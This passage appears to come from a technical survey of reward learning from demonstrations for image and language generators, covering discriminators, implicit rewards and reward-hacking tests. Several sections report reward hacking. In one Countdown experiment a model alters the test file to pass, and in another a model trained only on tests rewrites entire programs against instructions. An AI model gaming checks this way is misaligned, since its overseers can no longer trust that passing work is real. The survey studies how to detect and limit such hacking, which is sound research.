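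DDO's loss uses no pretrained encoder, yet it improved generators that were already very good. The training data alone must therefore contain information that ordinary training had missed, at least as measured by FID.

But FID is a weak measure here because Zheng and colleagues also used it to steer the training. In each round for the diffusion models, they trained about 20 versions with different values of α and β, measured FID at regular intervals, and started the next round from the checkpoint with the lowest FID. Because FID is computed from Inception's features, those features influenced which models were selected. A distance measured with another encoder would show whether the images had improved more generally.

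This search also took a lot of compute. Each version ran on eight A100 GPUs, and the generator for 512-pixel images took 28 rounds of about two days each. If all 20 versions ran to the end, they used roughly 215,000 GPU-hours. That is nearly twice the compute of the original training, although Zheng and colleagues stress that a single round takes less than 1% of it (0.34% for this generator). Adjoint matching needed at most about 500 GPU-hours for each value of λ, although on different generators.

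A smaller gain takes far less compute. EDM2-S reached an FID of 1.31 after three of its 24 rounds, and VAR needed only two rounds, which took about 1,200 GPU-hours for the larger model, including the search. *Few-Step Diffusion Language Models via Trajectory Self-Distillation* (2026) has since applied the DDO loss to text generators that write in a few steps.

### Photographs paired with damaged copies

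The choice of negatives matters more with only a few hundred real images. Weiyan Chen and colleagues, who compared photographs and popular generated images as positives, use two kinds of negatives in two stages.

The first stage uses samples from the generator. Its loss comes from Diffusion-DRO, a method introduced in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025). As in DDO, an image's score is how much better the model removes noise from it than a frozen copy does. Diffusion-DRO raises a real image's score relative to that of a fresh sample from the current model until the real image leads by a small margin. In the paper's user study, people preferred Diffusion-DRO's images to those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 75% of comparisons and to those of Diffusion-DPO in 56.67%. If the study used 60 prompts, as Weiyan Chen and colleagues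 did when they followed its protocol, the second figure would be 34 wins out of 60, which chance could easily produce.

The second stage pairs each photograph with a damaged copy of itself. One network finds the most eye-catching part of the photograph, and an older image generator redraws that part from the caption. The redrawn part usually looks worse, while the background and layout stay the same, so the two images differ mainly in quality. Weiyan Chen and colleagues drop pairs whose images have nearly the same PickScore. Their filters reduce 25,096 photographs to 4,041 pairs, of which they keep the top 512 by PickScore. Preparing the data takes about 52 GPU-hours. Diffusion-DPO then trains the generator to favour the undamaged photographs.

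The table compares the result with Diffusion-DPO on 851,000 human-labelled pairs. Higher is better throughout.

| Generator and training data | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv3 | DeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, unchanged | 20.65 | 0.16 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| Human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 0.33 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| 512 photographs | 21.04 | 0.38 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Photographs without any filtering | 20.88 | 0.22 | 6.91 | 3.94 |
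| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, unchanged | 22.42 | 0.79 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| Human-labelled pairs | 22.70 | 0.97 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| 512 photographs | 22.80 | 1.08 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

The 512 photographs matched or beat the human labels on all four measures. Without filtering, the photographs did worse than the labels on PickScore and ImageReward but still did better on HPSv3 and DeQA, the measure of technical quality. Real images therefore seem to carry information about technical quality by themselves, while part of the gain in predicted preference depends on the filtering.

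On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the first stage alone raised HPSv3 more than the second alone did (6.83 versus 6.11), while the second raised DeQA more (3.93 versus 3.75). How the damaged copies were made mattered less. Replacing them with new images generated from the captions gave an HPSv3 of 7.09 and a DeQA of 4.00.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on photographs did not appear to harm its anime or concept art. In a user study, the fine-tuned model beat the original on 73% of prompts for each style. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 60% of anime prompts and 67% of concept art prompts. Each of these percentages comes from only 15 prompts, so the comparison with Diffusion-DPO is weak evidence.

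Weiyan Chen and colleagues also trained on the photographs after preference training. They started from one generator trained with Diffusion-DPO and another trained with Flow-GRPO, and report that every automatic score rose for both. The images regained natural lighting and colours that optimising a preference reward had washed out. Beltran-Velez and colleagues instead corrected errors first and trained on preferences afterwards. Ending with real data can also repair damage done by the preference reward, but it may undo some of the taste the developer wanted to add.

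### How implicit rewards generalise

The log ratio between a model and its frozen copy is called an implicit reward. A more conventional, explicit reward for text takes the language model's internal representation of the whole answer and applies a linear head to it, like the head on a frozen image encoder. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward from the same language models, with the same preference pairs and loss, and measured how often each was higher for the better of two answers.

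Their tests used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and three training runs per setting. The explicit reward was usually more accurate on new answers of the same kind as the training data, and on paraphrases and translations of those answers. The implicit reward did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, so its weakness is specific to changes in wording.

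Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each reward changes during training. Suppose a good answer is "the train leaves at noon". To raise its implicit reward, training makes "noon" more likely after "the train leaves at". The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so "midday" may become less likely, which lowers the implicit reward of the equally good answer "the train leaves at midday". An explicit reward depends on the representation of the whole answer. If the two sentences have similar representations, raising the explicit reward of one also raises the other's.

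They also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the same model must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They proved that a model can recognise good answers without being able to write them. An implicit reward can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of e^(δ/β). With δ = β, that factor is about 2.7, so a model that was right once in a billion attempts could judge answers perfectly and still be right only about three times in a billion.

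One experiment produced such a model using routes that must visit every point in a network exactly once before returning to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward, but the model did not write a single correct route.

This is a problem for the idea of building the reward into the generator. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, learning to tell real examples from generated ones is the same as learning to produce realistic ones. In practice, a model can get much better at telling them apart without getting better at generating. A separate reward is still useful in that case because it can pick the best of many generated answers, provided the generator sometimes produces good ones.

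SPIN's reward has the same form as the one Razin and colleagues studied, so it probably also depends on wording. It may even depend on wording more, because demonstrations from one source have a recognisable style that makes them easy to tell from the model's own answers. Razin and colleagues did not test images. But diffusion models compare noise-removal errors pixel by pixel, or on a compressed version of the image, so an implicit reward may similarly give too much weight to details that people ignore.

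### When the simpler pipeline is enough

The single loss is a good choice when a developer has thousands of demonstrations that are clearly better than the language model's own answers. The developer needs only the model, a frozen copy and a DPO-style training setup, and one or two rounds bring most of the benefit. The single loss also makes sense for data without a good pretrained encoder, since a separate discriminator would then lose its main advantage.

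A separate discriminator is better when the developer wants to inspect the reward before changing the generator, or also use it for filtering and ranking. It is also safer for images when a strong encoder is available. With the single loss, the generator has to learn whatever separates the real examples from the generated ones, including differences in file format or answer length, so it is even more important to match the two sets beforehand.

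For text, a developer can check for the main weakness after the first round by paraphrasing 100 held-out demonstrations, without changing their meaning or quality, and comparing the log ratios of the originals and the paraphrases. If the paraphrases score about as low as the model's own answers, the training has mostly taught wording, and further rounds are unlikely to teach much else.

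## Rewards from written demonstrations for language models

A separate reward model depends less on exact wording than a log ratio between two language models does, but it is still harder to build and use for text than for images, partly because text is discrete. A pixel can become slightly brighter, so the slope of a discriminator's score shows which small changes would improve an image, and adjoint matching relies on that slope. Because words can't be changed by small amounts, the developer instead has the model write several answers, scores each one, and makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less. This procedure, called a policy gradient, usually gives one score for a whole answer and doesn't show which words to change.

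Text also carries signs of who wrote it. A person, GPT-4 and a small open model answer the same question with different lengths, layouts and stock phrases, and a discriminator can learn these differences without learning whether an answer is good. Suppose 80% of the demonstrations but only 40% of the model's answers are correct, and 95% of the demonstrations but only 5% of the model's answers use bullet points. If the two properties are independent, being correct raises the ideal logit by 1.79, and using bullet points raises it by 5.89. Bullet points therefore raise the reward more than three times as much as correctness does, and they dominate it as the faint grid did in the earlier image example.

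The first problem for text GANs was that text is discrete. A GAN's generator normally learns from the discriminator's gradient, which can't pass through discrete tokens. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) dates the use of policy gradients to get around this problem to 2017. Later work tried to make training more stable, and a 2018 paper was titled *Language GANs Falling Short*. Current methods start with language models that already write fluently, so the discriminator has much less to correct.

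### Finding the reward that explains the demonstrations

One approach is to look for the reward whose ideal fine-tuned model would be most likely to write the demonstrations. Jiaxiang Li and colleagues, who trained models on the chosen answers from Anthropic-HH, set this up as two nested problems. The inner problem is ordinary KL-regularised reinforcement learning, which turns a reward r into the model p∗(y) = p_base(y) · exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where y is an answer. The outer problem adjusts r to maximise the average over the demonstrations of

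log p∗(y) = log p_base(y) + λ r(y) − log Z

Raising r on a demonstration increases the middle term, but raising r everywhere also increases Z. The slope of log Z is λ times the average slope of r over answers from p∗, so the slope of the whole objective is

λ · [average slope of r over demonstrations − average slope of r over answers from p∗]

Each update therefore raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers that of the language model's own answers. The derivation uses no classifier but produces the same contrast between expert and generated text. In practice, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model takes one or more of these gradient steps, and the language model trains on the new reward before answering the next batch.

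If the reward could be any function, the best p∗ would be the distribution of the demonstrations, which is also the target of ordinary supervised training. Any advantage must therefore come from limits on the reward. In an example from Li and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, equally likely under the base model, and one of them is the only demonstration. Supervised training gives that answer a probability of 100%. If rewards must lie between 0 and R, the two-level method gives it e^(λR)/(e^(λR) + 2), which is 79% when λR = 2, and leaves 11% for each of the others. (The paper's table lists twice the correct probability for each of the others, which would make the total exceed 100%.) The difference from supervised training comes entirely from the cap on the reward, since the result approaches the supervised one as R grows.

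Li and colleagues applied the method to models with about one and seven billion parameters and report a rise from 59.47% to 61.03% on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of standard tests. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a version with separate networks for the reward and the model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on summaries of Reddit posts, and Mistral-7B on UltraChat. In comparisons judged by ChatGPT, their models won more often than models trained with supervision or SPIN. OpenAI's models generated the UltraChat answers, so on that dataset ChatGPT may favour a model for learning a style like its own. Zeng and colleagues also report improvements on the leaderboard tests, where this bias is less of a concern because most of the tests have right and wrong answers.

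Zeng and colleagues also prove that a limited number of demonstrations is enough to estimate the outer objective. If rewards lie between 0 and C_r and no answer has a log-probability below C_p under the reference model, then with N demonstrations the error is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

(C_r − C_p) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

With rewards up to 10, log-probabilities down to −100 and 10,000 demonstrations, the error is below 1.5 with 95% confidence. But the bound doesn't account for the reward model's flexibility. It applies to a reward chosen before seeing the demonstrations, so it does not rule out overfitting when the reward model is trained on them.

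### Taking positives and negatives from the same model

In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) address the authorship problem by changing both sides of the comparison. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations with ordinary supervised training. They then use answers from the fine-tuned model as positives and answers from the same model before fine-tuning as negatives. Neither set contains the demonstrations, so the discriminator cannot use habits of the demonstrator that the model cannot pick up.

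In Sun and van der Schaar's tests, this choice beat the two obvious alternatives, which use the demonstrations as positives and take the negatives from either the initial or the fine-tuned model. They expected the fine-tuned model to be an especially poor source of negatives to compare with demonstrations, because its answers are already close to them in quality and differ mostly in style.

The ideal logit for their discriminator is log(p_SFT(y)/p_init(y)), where p_init is the initial model and p_SFT the fine-tuned one. This log-ratio is the fine-tuned model's implicit reward, so the two language models are enough to compute it without a discriminator. A trained discriminator may still be better, because Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards generalize better to new wordings. But the discriminator cannot learn anything from the demonstrations that supervised training missed.

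The reward instead amplifies the changes that supervised training has already made. Suppose the initial model declines 20% of harmful requests and the fine-tuned model declines 60%. With λ = 1 and the fine-tuned model as the starting point, the reward multiplies the share of refusals by 0.6/0.2 = 3 and the share of other answers by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which gives 90% refusals after rescaling. The reward also amplifies any style the model has learned. If a stock phrase opens 1% of the initial model's answers and 10% of the fine-tuned model's, the reward raises its share to 55%, even if only 10% of the demonstrations open with it. The remedy therefore removes only the differences in style that the model fails to imitate.

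Sun and van der Schaar used prompts from Anthropic-HH and had GPT-4 write the demonstrations, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the harmlessness demonstrations and Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma on the helpfulness demonstrations. They then used the reward to select the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4 compared these selections with the fine-tuned model's answers without selection and with answers selected by a reward trained on human preference labels.

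| Task | Selection by the demonstration reward against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness (GPT-2) | No selection | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| Harmlessness (GPT-2) | Selection by the preference reward | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| Helpfulness (Gemma) | No selection | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Helpfulness (Gemma) | Selection by the preference reward | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |

The demonstration reward did better than a reward trained on preference labels on harmlessness and somewhat worse on helpfulness. The comparison favours the demonstration reward because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, although scoring with publicly available reward models gave similar results. The demonstration reward also had the advantage of training on answers from the models it ranked, while the preference labels were for answers collected before Gemma existed, so the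 preference reward had to rank unfamiliar text.

### Pretraining a reward on authorship

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a method that trains a reward model to recognize whether the same language model wrote two answers. POLAR first collects answers to the same prompts from a large pool of language models. The reward model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Pretraining with the Bradley–Terry loss teaches it to give a higher score when the reference and candidate come from the same model than when they come from different ones.

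This can teach something about quality without any labels. Suppose the pool contains two equally common models, one that answers a question correctly 80% of the time and another that does so 20% of the time. If the reference is correct, it probably came from the better model. When a candidate from the same model as the reference is then compared with one from the other model, only the first is correct in 52% of cases and only the second in 16%. The ideal reward is therefore log(0.52/0.16) = 1.18 higher for a correct candidate. If the reference is incorrect, the reward favours incorrect candidates by the same amount. Similarly, if one model opens 80% of its answers with a greeting and the other 20%, a reference that opens with a greeting makes the reward 1.18 higher for candidates that do the same.

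A second stage therefore has human annotators rank three answers that one model wrote to the same prompt. The best answer serves as the reference, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst. Because the same model wrote all three answers, the reward model can't use authorship to predict their ranking.

The resulting reward models have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. The larger one agreed with preferences on 81.0% of comparisons in science and mathematics, while leading earlier reward models agreed on 54.8%. In creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. Reinforcement learning with POLAR as the reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's average score on 20 benchmarks from 47.36% to 56.33%, and Qwen2.5 32B's from 64.49% to 70.47%.

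POLAR needs fewer labels than a conventional reward model, but people or a strong model must still supply rankings for its second stage and a good reference answer for every prompt used afterwards. A conventional reward model scores an answer without a reference, so part of POLAR's lead may come from the reference, which helps most on a science question with one correct result.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

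Companies often sell access to a language model without revealing its probabilities, so a developer who wants to distil it into a smaller model has only its written answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained open models on about 200,000 prompts with answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs a score. Throughout training, the discriminator learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's answer to the same prompt, and the student learns, using GRPO, to write answers that score higher.

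The table gives average scores from GPT-4o on held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Supervised training | Discriminator reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Every student scored higher when trained with the discriminator reward than with supervised training, though the differences were small. The largest student outscored its teacher, which suggests that the scoring scale no longer separates good models. Human evaluation gave clearer results. In almost all comparisons, annotators preferred the student trained with the discriminator more than half the time and the model it was compared with less than 30% of the time.

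The supervised student shared more short word sequences with the teacher but scored lower. Copying a teacher's phrases is therefore different from copying what makes its answers good. The discriminator reward seems to have encouraged less phrase copying.

Ye and colleagues also trained a discriminator against the supervised student, then kept it fixed and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. Fixed discriminators worked much better for images, perhaps partly because an image has a set number of pixels, while a language model can keep increasing a reward that rises with length by writing longer answers. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator was updated. However, Ye and colleagues still picked each final model from checkpoints whose answers had an acceptable length, so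 developers should keep monitoring length.

Leaving out the discriminator's initial training lowered the 7B student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, just below the score from supervised training alone. The 3B student scored 48.9 when the discriminator compared answers in pairs and 47.9 when it labelled each answer separately, probably because differences in topic cancel out within a pair.

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, a follow-up from September 2026, examines which of the student's answers the discriminator should train on. Its method reuses some earlier comparisons to train the discriminator, while the student still trains on fresh answers. Old answers might help because they change the density ratio that the discriminator learns. Suppose training reduces the share of the student's answers that are overlong from 30% to 0.1%, which matches the teacher's.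 A discriminator trained only on the latest answers then has an ideal logit of zero for overlong ones, so the student can drift back toward them until the discriminator learns to penalize them again. If half the negatives are old answers, the ideal logit is log(0.001/0.1505) = −5.0. But old answers also keep the reward penalizing faults that the student has already corrected, which can make the student overshoot.

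### A critic that works out which answer is better

A discriminator that judges by appearance is nearly useless for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, because a wrong solution can look exactly like a right one. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) therefore introduces RARO, a method whose critic writes out its reasoning before it decides. The critic sees a question with two answers, one from an expert and one from the model, and either picks one or declares a tie. It receives a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the model receives 1 when the critic picks the model's. One language model plays both roles and trains on both tasks together.

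A tie earns each side a fixed reward. Suppose the critic gets 0.55 for a tie, 1 for correctly choosing the expert's answer, and 0 for choosing wrongly. If it is 70% sure which answer is the expert's, it should choose, because choosing earns 0.7 on average, but if it is only 52% sure, it should declare a tie. Once the model's answers become indistinguishable from the expert's, the critic always declares a tie, all answers earn the same reward, and training stops changing the model. Without ties, the critic would have to guess, and the model would be trained on random rewards.

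The demonstrations contain answers without reasoning, and the critic judges only the model's final answer. The model can therefore use any reasoning that leads to an answer the critic accepts.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO with Qwen2.5 models on three tasks: Countdown, in which the model combines four numbers to make 24; DeepMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems; and poetry writing, in which GPT-5 compares the model's poem with a human expert's. The baselines include supervised training on the answers alone and on answers with explanations added by the base model. Another baseline uses three rounds of DPO to favour the expert's answer over the model's own, much like SPIN. A fourth uses reinforcement learning to reward reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable.

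| Training | Countdown accuracy (1.5B) | DeepMath accuracy (7B) | Poetry win rate (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised, answers only | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Supervised, with added explanations | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| DPO against own answers | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the expert answer's probability | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
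| Reinforcement learning with a correctness check | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

On Countdown, RARO closed about four fifths of the gap between the best method that trains without a correctness check and training with one. On DeepMath, it closed about half the gap for the 7B model but only about a quarter for the 1.5B model. Countdown suits the method because checking a formula takes far less work than finding one, whereas judging a DeepMath answer often means solving the problem. Countdown also suits it because the answers are short formulas, with almost no style for the critic to recognise.

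The poetry result is a large improvement, though GPT-5 still preferred the expert's poem three times out of four. Style could also affect this result more than any of the others, and Cai and colleagues report no human judgements for it.

On DeepMath, the full RARO method reached 41.3% accuracy with the 1.5B model, compared with 35.7% for supervised training alone. Each of three changes to the method removed most or all of that advantage. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without stored past answers for the critic, to 35.9% without the critic's written reasoning, and to 36.9% when the critic judged single answers instead of pairs. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy less, to 38.6%, and that drop is only about as large as its standard error.

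The critic remains useful after training. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5B model write 16 answers to each problem and used the critic to pick one through a knockout tournament, which raised accuracy from 41.3% to 53.6%. The model trained with a correctness check scored slightly lower, at 50.9%, but with only one answer per problem.

### Labelling by the final answer

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a discriminator on the reasoning itself. They argue that labelling all expert text good and all of the model's text bad teaches the discriminator to recognise style. In their method, R-AIRL, the positive examples are the expert's solutions and any of the model's solutions that reach the same final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions and damaged copies of the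 expert's.

Both sets now contain text from the expert and from the model, so authorship alone can't separate them. For school arithmetic, the damaged copies come from simple rules, such as changing a plus to a minus or altering a number. For science and medical questions, ChatGPT is given the correct solution and writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong answer.

In an experiment with Qwen2.5 3B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the choice of labels had a large effect. The trained model solved 31% of the problems with labels by author and 56% with labels by final answer. Adding damaged copies raised the second figure by at most two points, but improved the reward more. The reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 with labels by author to 0.47 with labels by final answer and 0.54 with damaged copies, while its correlation with correct formatting fell from 0.28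 to 0.11.

Fanconi and colleagues then compared R-AIRL with supervised training for three models on arithmetic, general science and medical questions. R-AIRL did better in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject. The largest gains were on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5 7B reached 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for supervised training. They tried rewards at three levels of detail and counted the best result for each combination, which somewhat favors R-AIRL. The complete results also omit the untrained models, so they don't show whether supervised training on the demonstrations made some of them worse.

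More detailed feedback was less stable. Qwen2.5 7B scored 85.8% on GSM8K with one judgement per solution but only 38.4% with one for every token. Each token's score contains errors, and training on hundreds of scores per solution seems to amplify them.

Whether R-AIRL still learns its reward from data alone depends partly on how "data alone" is defined. For arithmetic, it derives every label from the demonstrations, the model's own text and a few mechanical rules. But comparing the model's final answer with the expert's is the same as marking it against an answer key, so R-AIRL trains its reward on correctness labels that the demonstrations happen to contain. The method has no obvious counterpart for essays, which have no final answer to compare.

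A developer with such an answer key could also use it directly as the reward. Fanconi and colleagues tested reinforcement learning with this reward, which they class as external verification, and it beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations. So the learned reward has little advantage for training on questions whose answers are known.

Its advantage is that it can score solutions to new questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 solutions improved accuracy in 26 of 27 settings. The model that had fallen to 38.4% gained the most, at 17.4 points. Models that already solved more than three quarters of the GSM8K problems gained 1.5 to 3.7 points. Rewards trained on one subject also helped choose solutions in the others.

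The reward can also show where a solution goes wrong. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted an error into a correct arithmetic solution, the best reward's score dropped most sharply near the error 86.1% of the time, compared with about 56% by chance. However, they inserted the same kinds of error the discriminator had trained on, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate.

### Combining demonstrations with a correctness check

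When a task has an automatic check, the check can determine correctness, so the discriminator doesn't have to. Damani and colleagues give an answer zero reward if it fails the check. If it passes, its reward is the discriminator's probability that the answer is a demonstration. They use the probability instead of the logit because the logit can be negative, which would give a correct answer a lower reward than an incorrect one. For example, a probability of 0.2 corresponds to a logit of −1.39. They keep training the discriminator as the language model changes.

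In one experiment, Qwen2.5 7B fixed bugs in Python programs. Human programmers usually change a few lines, but a model trained only to pass the tests often rewrote the entire program, despite instructions not to. Training with the combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as training on the tests alone did, and kept the edits about as small as human ones.

For stories, the check is another language model that decides whether the model's story or a human's is better, so this experiment relies on an AI's preferences as well as demonstrations. The combined reward raised the model's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5. Training on the check alone produced a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human ones.

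In a version of Countdown, the model submits both a solution and the file that tests it, so it can pass by altering the test. When the test result was the only reward, Qwen2.5 3B abandoned the arithmetic and altered the test. Adding the discriminator reduced cheating to about 1% and raised the share of puzzles actually solved from 20% to 60%. With a KL penalty, cheating stayed above 96% at every strength tested. However, the strongest penalty corresponds to λ = 100, so the experiment provides little evidence about penalties strong enough to keep the model near its starting point.

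About 10% of the demonstrations for this task also cheated. An ideal discriminator would stop penalising cheating once it was as rare in the model's passing answers as in the demonstrations, yet the model ended up cheating much less often than that. Perhaps cheating became so rare that the model had few examples from which to relearn it. If more of the demonstrations cheated, the discriminator would do less to prevent it, because cheating would be weaker evidence that an answer came from the model.

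Damani and colleagues limit style shortcuts by controlling what the discriminator receives. When it received full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. They then had another language model summarise each story's plot, style and tone, and gave the discriminator only the summary. Training became steadier and the stories scored higher. Like a frozen image encoder, the summary leaves out some details, and the discriminator cannot correct flaws in them, such as a clumsy sentence.

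Without the check, Damani and colleagues' discriminator did not improve accuracy on bug fixing and helped little on the arithmetic puzzles. RARO's critic, also without a check, did nearly as well on a similar puzzle as training with a check. The difference is probably due to how they judge answers. RARO's critic is given the expert's answer to the same question and reasons before deciding, whereas the discriminator scores one answer at a time without working through the problem. That is enough to recognise a small edit, but not to tell whether the edit fixes the bug.

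## Testing whether the reward can be trusted

Fine-tuning raises the reward whether or not the outputs improve, so a high reward afterward is not evidence that the reward is sound. Testing takes the least work before fine-tuning, when fixing a fault only requires retraining the discriminator.

### Before training: shortcuts in the files

The discriminator may be recognising file formats, so this is the first possibility to rule out. *Fake or JPEG?* (2024) examined a detector trained on JPEG photographs and uncompressed Midjourney images. The detector classified 80.4% of new face photographs as real when the files were uncompressed, 94.8% after light JPEG compression and 100% after heavier compression. Compression can't make a photograph more genuine, so the detector partly relied on JPEG traces.

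An experiment in *AEROBLADE* (2024) used only generated images and labelled half of them real. A published detector, which takes a map of each image's reconstruction error as input, was about 50% accurate, as it should be. When the experimenters saved the maps of the "real" half as JPEGs, the detector became almost perfectly accurate.

A developer can test whether the discriminator can exploit differences in how the files were processed. Using only generated samples, the developer puts a random half through the same file processing as the photographs, labels that half real, and trains the discriminator. If its accuracy on held-out samples is clearly above 50%, the processing leaves differences that the discriminator can exploit. The developer should then equalise the files, retrain on real and generated examples, and measure how much accuracy remains. For text, the equivalent is a classifier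 that receives only each answer's length and layout. If it does nearly as well as the discriminator, the reward may mostly reflect length and layout.

*How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) used a dataset in which the photographs were JPEGs and the generated images were not. Compression seemed to improve one detector. Equalising the formats overturned that finding but did not change the ranking of which generators were easiest to detect.

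### Before training: the scale of the logit

To check the logit's scale, fit two numbers, b and c, to held-out real and generated examples:

P(real) = σ(b · logit + c)

A well-calibrated discriminator gives b = 1. If b is 0.5, the logits are twice as large as they should be, and λ = 1 acts like λ = 2. In the earlier example, this would give 98% well-formed hands instead of 90%. Multiplying every logit by b corrects the overall scale.

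The developer can also use the held-out samples to predict the result of fine-tuning, by weighting each generated sample by exp(λ · logit) with the λ planned for training. The share of the total weight that falls on one kind of image is its predicted share at the optimum. At λ = 5, this could reveal the rainbow texture described earlier. Only one image in 10,000 has it, but a set of 10,000 samples has a 63% chance of including at least one, which the developer would find among the samples with the largest weights. This method can't reveal exploits that the base generator almost never produces.

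### Before training: agreement with people

Fine-tuning compares the generator's outputs with each other, so the human check should compare them too. People choose between two of the generator's outputs for the same prompt, and the developer counts how often the reward is higher for the output they chose.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 202 pairs of images in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. In each pair, only one image had a visible artefact, such as a distorted object. A tie counts as half.

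| Reward | What it scores | Higher score for the clean image |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | Human preference | 53% |
| ImageReward | Human preference | 68% |
| Aesthetic Score | Attractiveness | 42% |
| DeQA | Technical quality | 51% |
| MANIQA | Technical quality | 39% |
| Grounding DINO | Presence of the requested objects | 58% |
| ORM | Match with the prompt | 56% |
| UnifiedReward | Quality and match | 65% |
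| ArtifactReward | Absence of artefacts | 80% |

With 202 pairs, the margin of error is about 7 points, so HPSv2 and DeQA did no better than chance, and Aesthetic Score and MANIQA seem biased toward the damaged images. Grounding DINO, an object detector, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

Hong and colleagues then trained Janus-Pro, an open image generator, using HPSv2, Grounding DINO and ORM as separate rewards, and the first two together. HPSv2 produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, and on the smaller Janus-Pro the metrics began to collapse after about 1,200 of 3,000 steps. Grounding DINO and ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. All four runs had the same structural faults, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Combining two rewards moderated the changes but did not remove these faults, because neither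 reward reliably penalised them.

Their remedy is ArtifactReward, shown in the last row of the table. It scores an image by the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts. An automatic procedure improves the wording of the question using about 200 labelled images. The 80% may be inflated if those images overlap with the test pairs.

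Training the larger Janus-Pro with HPSv2 alone lowered its realism score, as judged by GPT-4o, from the untrained model's 0.55 to 0.47. Adding ArtifactReward raised realism to 0.66 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.65 to 0.58. On the smaller model, every reward used alone raised realism above the untrained model's 0.36. A flawed reward can apparently still help a weak generator, much as 500 positives helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 more than SDXL.

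A discriminator trained on photographs should catch some of the flaws these rewards miss, such as merged bodies, which are rare in photographs. Its success depends on its encoder, and Hong and colleagues did not test such a discriminator. A developer can test one with about 200 pairs from the generator in question. ArtifactReward is also a useful example of how to build such a reward from few labels. Its good and bad examples are both generated images, so the reward is less likely to distinguish them by differences in file history.

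### During training: when reward and quality part

A reward that passes these tests can still fail once the outputs change. Usually the reward and real quality rise together at first, then quality falls while the reward keeps rising. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with establishing this for learned reward models in 2023, and reports the same pattern in language models rewarded for meeting a checklist. On medical questions, an independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, even though the checklist reward climbed to 72%. On science questions, the independent score fell 22 points from its peak.

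True quality can fall as soon as optimisation begins. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) analyses a model small enough to solve exactly. When the reward overrated outputs that were rare at the start, true quality rose from 0.31 to 0.67 as optimisation strengthened, then fell to 0.40. When the largest error was on an output that was already common, quality fell from the beginning. The first independent measurement of quality should therefore come early.

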